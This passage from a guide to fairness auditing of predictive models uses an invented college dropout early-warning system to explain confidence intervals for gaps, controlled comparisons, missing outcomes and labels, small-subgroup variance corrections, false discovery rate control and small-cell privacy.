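The college should repeat this step after any attempt to fix the system. In Ontario, McConvey and colleagues tested six methods that adjust a model's output without changing the model. Two, as implemented, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. For residency, this meant favouring international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often than for domestic students. One of the two made the predictions for international students even more favourable, which raised the share of struggling international students the model missed from 56% to 77%.

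Another method narrowed the gap between women and men from 16 percentage points to 10 by missing more struggling students in both groups. The share missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. This would have looked like an improvement if only the gap had been reported.

### State the uncertainty

An audit should report every rate with a confidence interval and the number of people the rate is based on. The most important interval is the one for the gap between groups. In the invented college, the share of dropouts that the system misses is 31 percentage points higher among older women than among younger women, with a 95% interval of 19 to 44 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

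Wang warns against judging a gap by whether two groups' separate intervals overlap. Suppose a system misses 80 of 200 dropouts in one group and 102 of 200 in another. The groups' intervals, 33–47% and 44–58%, overlap, but the interval for the gap is 1 to 21 percentage points, which excludes zero.

The calculation also assumes that the records are independent. If the college scores each student every term, 4,000 rows may describe only 1,000 students. An auditor who treats the rows as separate people will then get intervals that are too narrow. Wang recommends resampling whole people instead of rows, and reporting how many people there are.

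### Why equal error rates can mislead

Unequal error rates don't always mean a model is worse for one group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, tested on unlimited and representative data, will usually have different error rates in groups whose members face different risks.

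Suppose each group has 100 students, and every student has either a 60% or a 20% chance of dropping out. The model assigns each student the correct probability, and the college flags those with a 60% chance.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a 60% chance | 50 | 10 |
| Students with a 20% chance | 50 | 90 |
| Dropouts flagged | 30 | 6 |
| Dropouts missed | 10 | 18 |
| Share of dropouts missed | 25% | 75% |

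The model treats students with the same risk alike, and its predictions are as accurate as possible for each of them. It misses more dropouts in group 2 because most dropouts in that group come from its many low-risk students. The college could equalise the rates by ignoring high-risk students in group 1, but that would help nobody.

This probably explains some of the gap in Ontario. The published rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded, so a larger share of the international students who struggled may have looked likely to succeed at enrolment.

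Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison. The auditor picks a factor that might explain the gap, such as students' earlier grades, and reweights the whole population to match the subgroup on that factor. If the reweighted error rate matches the subgroup's own rate, the factor explains the gap. In the example, giving group 1 the same mix of risks as group 2 raises its share of missed dropouts to 75%, which removes the gap.

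Using American census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the racial gaps in a model that predicted income than in one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. The relationship between those characteristics and the outcome seemed to differ more by race for insurance than for income.

A controlled comparison can also make a bad model look acceptable. If the college flagged students with a 20% chance of dropping out and ignored those with a 60% chance, it would miss 75% of dropouts in group 1 and 25% in group 2, and reweighting would explain that gap just as well. The auditor should also report the ordinary error rates and check that the model is reasonably accurate. Explaining a gap doesn't justify it, either. If group 1's students are at high risk because their schools were underfunded, the college may still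 have a duty to help them.

### When the records leave people out

The examples so far assume that the records represent the students. Suppose two groups each have 100 dropouts, and the system misses 40 in each. In the second group, 30 of the missed students left without telling anyone, and the college recorded their outcome as unknown. An auditor who deleted those records would find that the system missed only 10 of 70, or 14%, and would conclude that the system served the second group much better than the first.

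Deleting such records is common practice, and McConvey and colleagues did it too. Whether it does harm depends on why the records are missing. Pfohl and colleagues show that if missingness depends only on students' characteristics or group, the best model for each group in the available data is also the best for that group when all students are included. If missingness also depends on the outcome, a model can look equally reliable for each group in the available data when it isn't.

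The auditor should report how many students in each group have unknown outcomes and try to trace a sample of them, because neither more data of the same kind nor a controlled comparison will make up for the missing outcomes.

### Small groups exaggerate differences

Splitting a population into many subgroups makes their results look more unequal, even if the system treats them all equally well. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this in every common summary of differences between groups that they tested, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates. For the variance, the exaggeration has a simple formula:

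expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance

If a group has n people and a true rate of p, the sampling variance of its observed rate is p(1 − p)/n. With 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, that variance is 0.0032. The observed accuracies would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, even though the true accuracies are the same.

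The remedy is to estimate the sampling variance and subtract it from the observed variance. In the invented college, the four subgroups' shares of missed dropouts have a standard deviation of 13.9 points, which the correction lowers only to 13.0. But if the auditor also split each subgroup equally among ten courses, the 40 resulting subgroups would have only 24 or 6 dropouts each, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points.

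Confidence intervals need a further correction. Bootstrapping adds chance differences between groups to those already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract the sampling variance about twice. In simulations with 100 equal groups, 99.7% of the 95% intervals contained the true variance of zero after the double correction, while none did with a single correction or no correction.

This can change an audit's conclusion. On the Adult income data, ordinary intervals indicated that a model's true positive rate differed by race and by age. After the double correction, Lum and colleagues couldn't rule out that the rates were equal.

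### Testing many subgroups

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If an auditor runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level on a perfectly fair system, about five will look significant.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish flagging, which means listing subgroups that the system probably serves badly, from certifying, which means stating with confidence that it serves a subgroup well enough. They argue that a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, so certifying needs a stricter standard.

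When flagging subgroups, the auditor limits the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each of the m subgroups and sorts these values from smallest to largest. To keep the rate at or below 10%, the auditor finds the last p-value in the list that is no larger than 0.1 × its position ÷ m, then flags its subgroup and all those before it.

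Suppose an auditor tests 20 subgroups. Five have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.04, and the rest have p-values above 0.1. The limits for those five are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the auditor flags the first four. The stricter Bonferroni method, which keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 10%, uses a limit of 0.005 for every subgroup and flags only two.

Cherian and Candès applied their method to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, divided by race, sex and age. They looked for subgroups in which the software wrongly rated people as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had focused on Black defendants. Cherian and Candès flagged nearly every subgroup of people under 25, and found that the problem among Black defendants was concentrated among the young.

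A subgroup may go unflagged because it is too small to test. To certify subgroups, the auditor needs confidence limits that hold for all of them at once, and these are wide for small subgroups. The guarantees are also exact only for large samples. In one simulation with 100 people, limits that should have held 90% of the time held 84% of the time.

An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a few main comparisons before seeing the results. Wang suggests treating everything else as exploratory until new data confirm it.

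### Missing demographic labels

Colleges often don't know which group a student belongs to. In Ontario, only 47% of students had a record of whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues left this attribute out of their comparisons.

Merging students into an "unknown gender" category isn't much better. The college's category combined non-binary students, students who preferred not to say and students with missing data. The published rates imply that 24 of the 42 students in this category in the test data were unsuccessful, and that the model missed 7 of those 24, or 29%. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 15% to 49%, and the students it covers may have little in common.

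Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied whether missing labels change an auditor's advice. Tomar ran audits on census data to choose which of five methods to recommend for making a model fairer. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods changed the recommendation 37% of the time, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it 54% of the time.

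Missing labels may still be harmful. Tomar hid them only from the methods and measured the results with complete labels, which a real auditor couldn't do. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so the 54% includes sampling variation as well as randomness in the software. The result does show that an auditor should rerun an audit before blaming a change on missing data.

The worst-served subgroup also changed often. When one method narrowed a gap by race or sex but worsened results for combinations of the two, the worst-served combination changed 73% of the time, compared with 58% between ordinary reruns. Auditors who name a worst-served subgroup should report how often it changes between reruns.

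Tomar proposes a list of things every audit should disclose, including the number of people with unknown labels, whether some groups are more likely to lack labels, and the rule for leaving out small groups.

### Privacy in small cells

Publishing results for small subgroups can reveal private information. If a table shows that all three Samoan students on a course dropped out, their classmates will know who they are. When Wisconsin released records about its early-warning system in response to a public-records request, it removed values for groups of fewer than 20 students, according to MuckRock's *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*.

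Removing a cell from a table may not be enough to hide its value. The invented college withholds the results of the 60 students whose sex it doesn't know, because only 9 of them dropped out. If it also published that the system missed 306 dropouts in total, anyone could subtract the 150 men and 150 women the system missed and learn that the other 6 were in the withheld group. The college should round the total or leave it out.

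Rules against publishing results for very small groups hide results that an audit often needs to examine. A college can give the full table to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential, and publish a version without the small groups' results. It can also combine several years of data until a group is large enough to report, if the system hasn't changed during those years.

### Hiring, lending and health

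The same steps work elsewhere, but the errors and the missing records differ.

In hiring, being selected is the benefit, so the harmful error is rejecting someone who would have done the job well. Employers record job performance only for the people they hire, but an auditor can still compare selection rates at each job's cutoff and check a sample of rejected applications by hand.

Lenders' records have the same gap, but lending involves loan amounts and interest rates as well as decisions, and the amounts and rates can have long tails. Two groups may pay the same average rate even though a few members of one group pay far more than similar borrowers. The auditor should compare each group's highest rates among people with similar credit records.

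When a high risk score brings extra care, the worst error a health system can make is to miss someone, as with early-warning systems. Groups often differ in how ill they are, partly because of living conditions, so controlled comparisons are especially useful. Delays need attention too. Wang describes a service where two groups have similar median waiting times, but a routing fault makes a few members of one group wait for hours. The median would not show this, but the 90th or 95th percentile could.

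### When a plain average is enough

Not every audit needs all these steps. The mean is enough for a question about totals, such as how much tutoring money a college spends per student in each group. Selection rates and error rates are enough for yes/no decisions at a fixed cutoff, though the auditor should still split them by subgroup.

A large gap in averages may also justify action on its own. If a system misses 70% of struggling women and 30% of struggling men, the college should investigate before calculating standard deviations.

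When a group is very small, the data may support only an average. In a group of 30 students, the lowest tenth is three people, and their scores are weak evidence about the next intake. The auditor can report the average with its uncertainty interval and talk to the three students.
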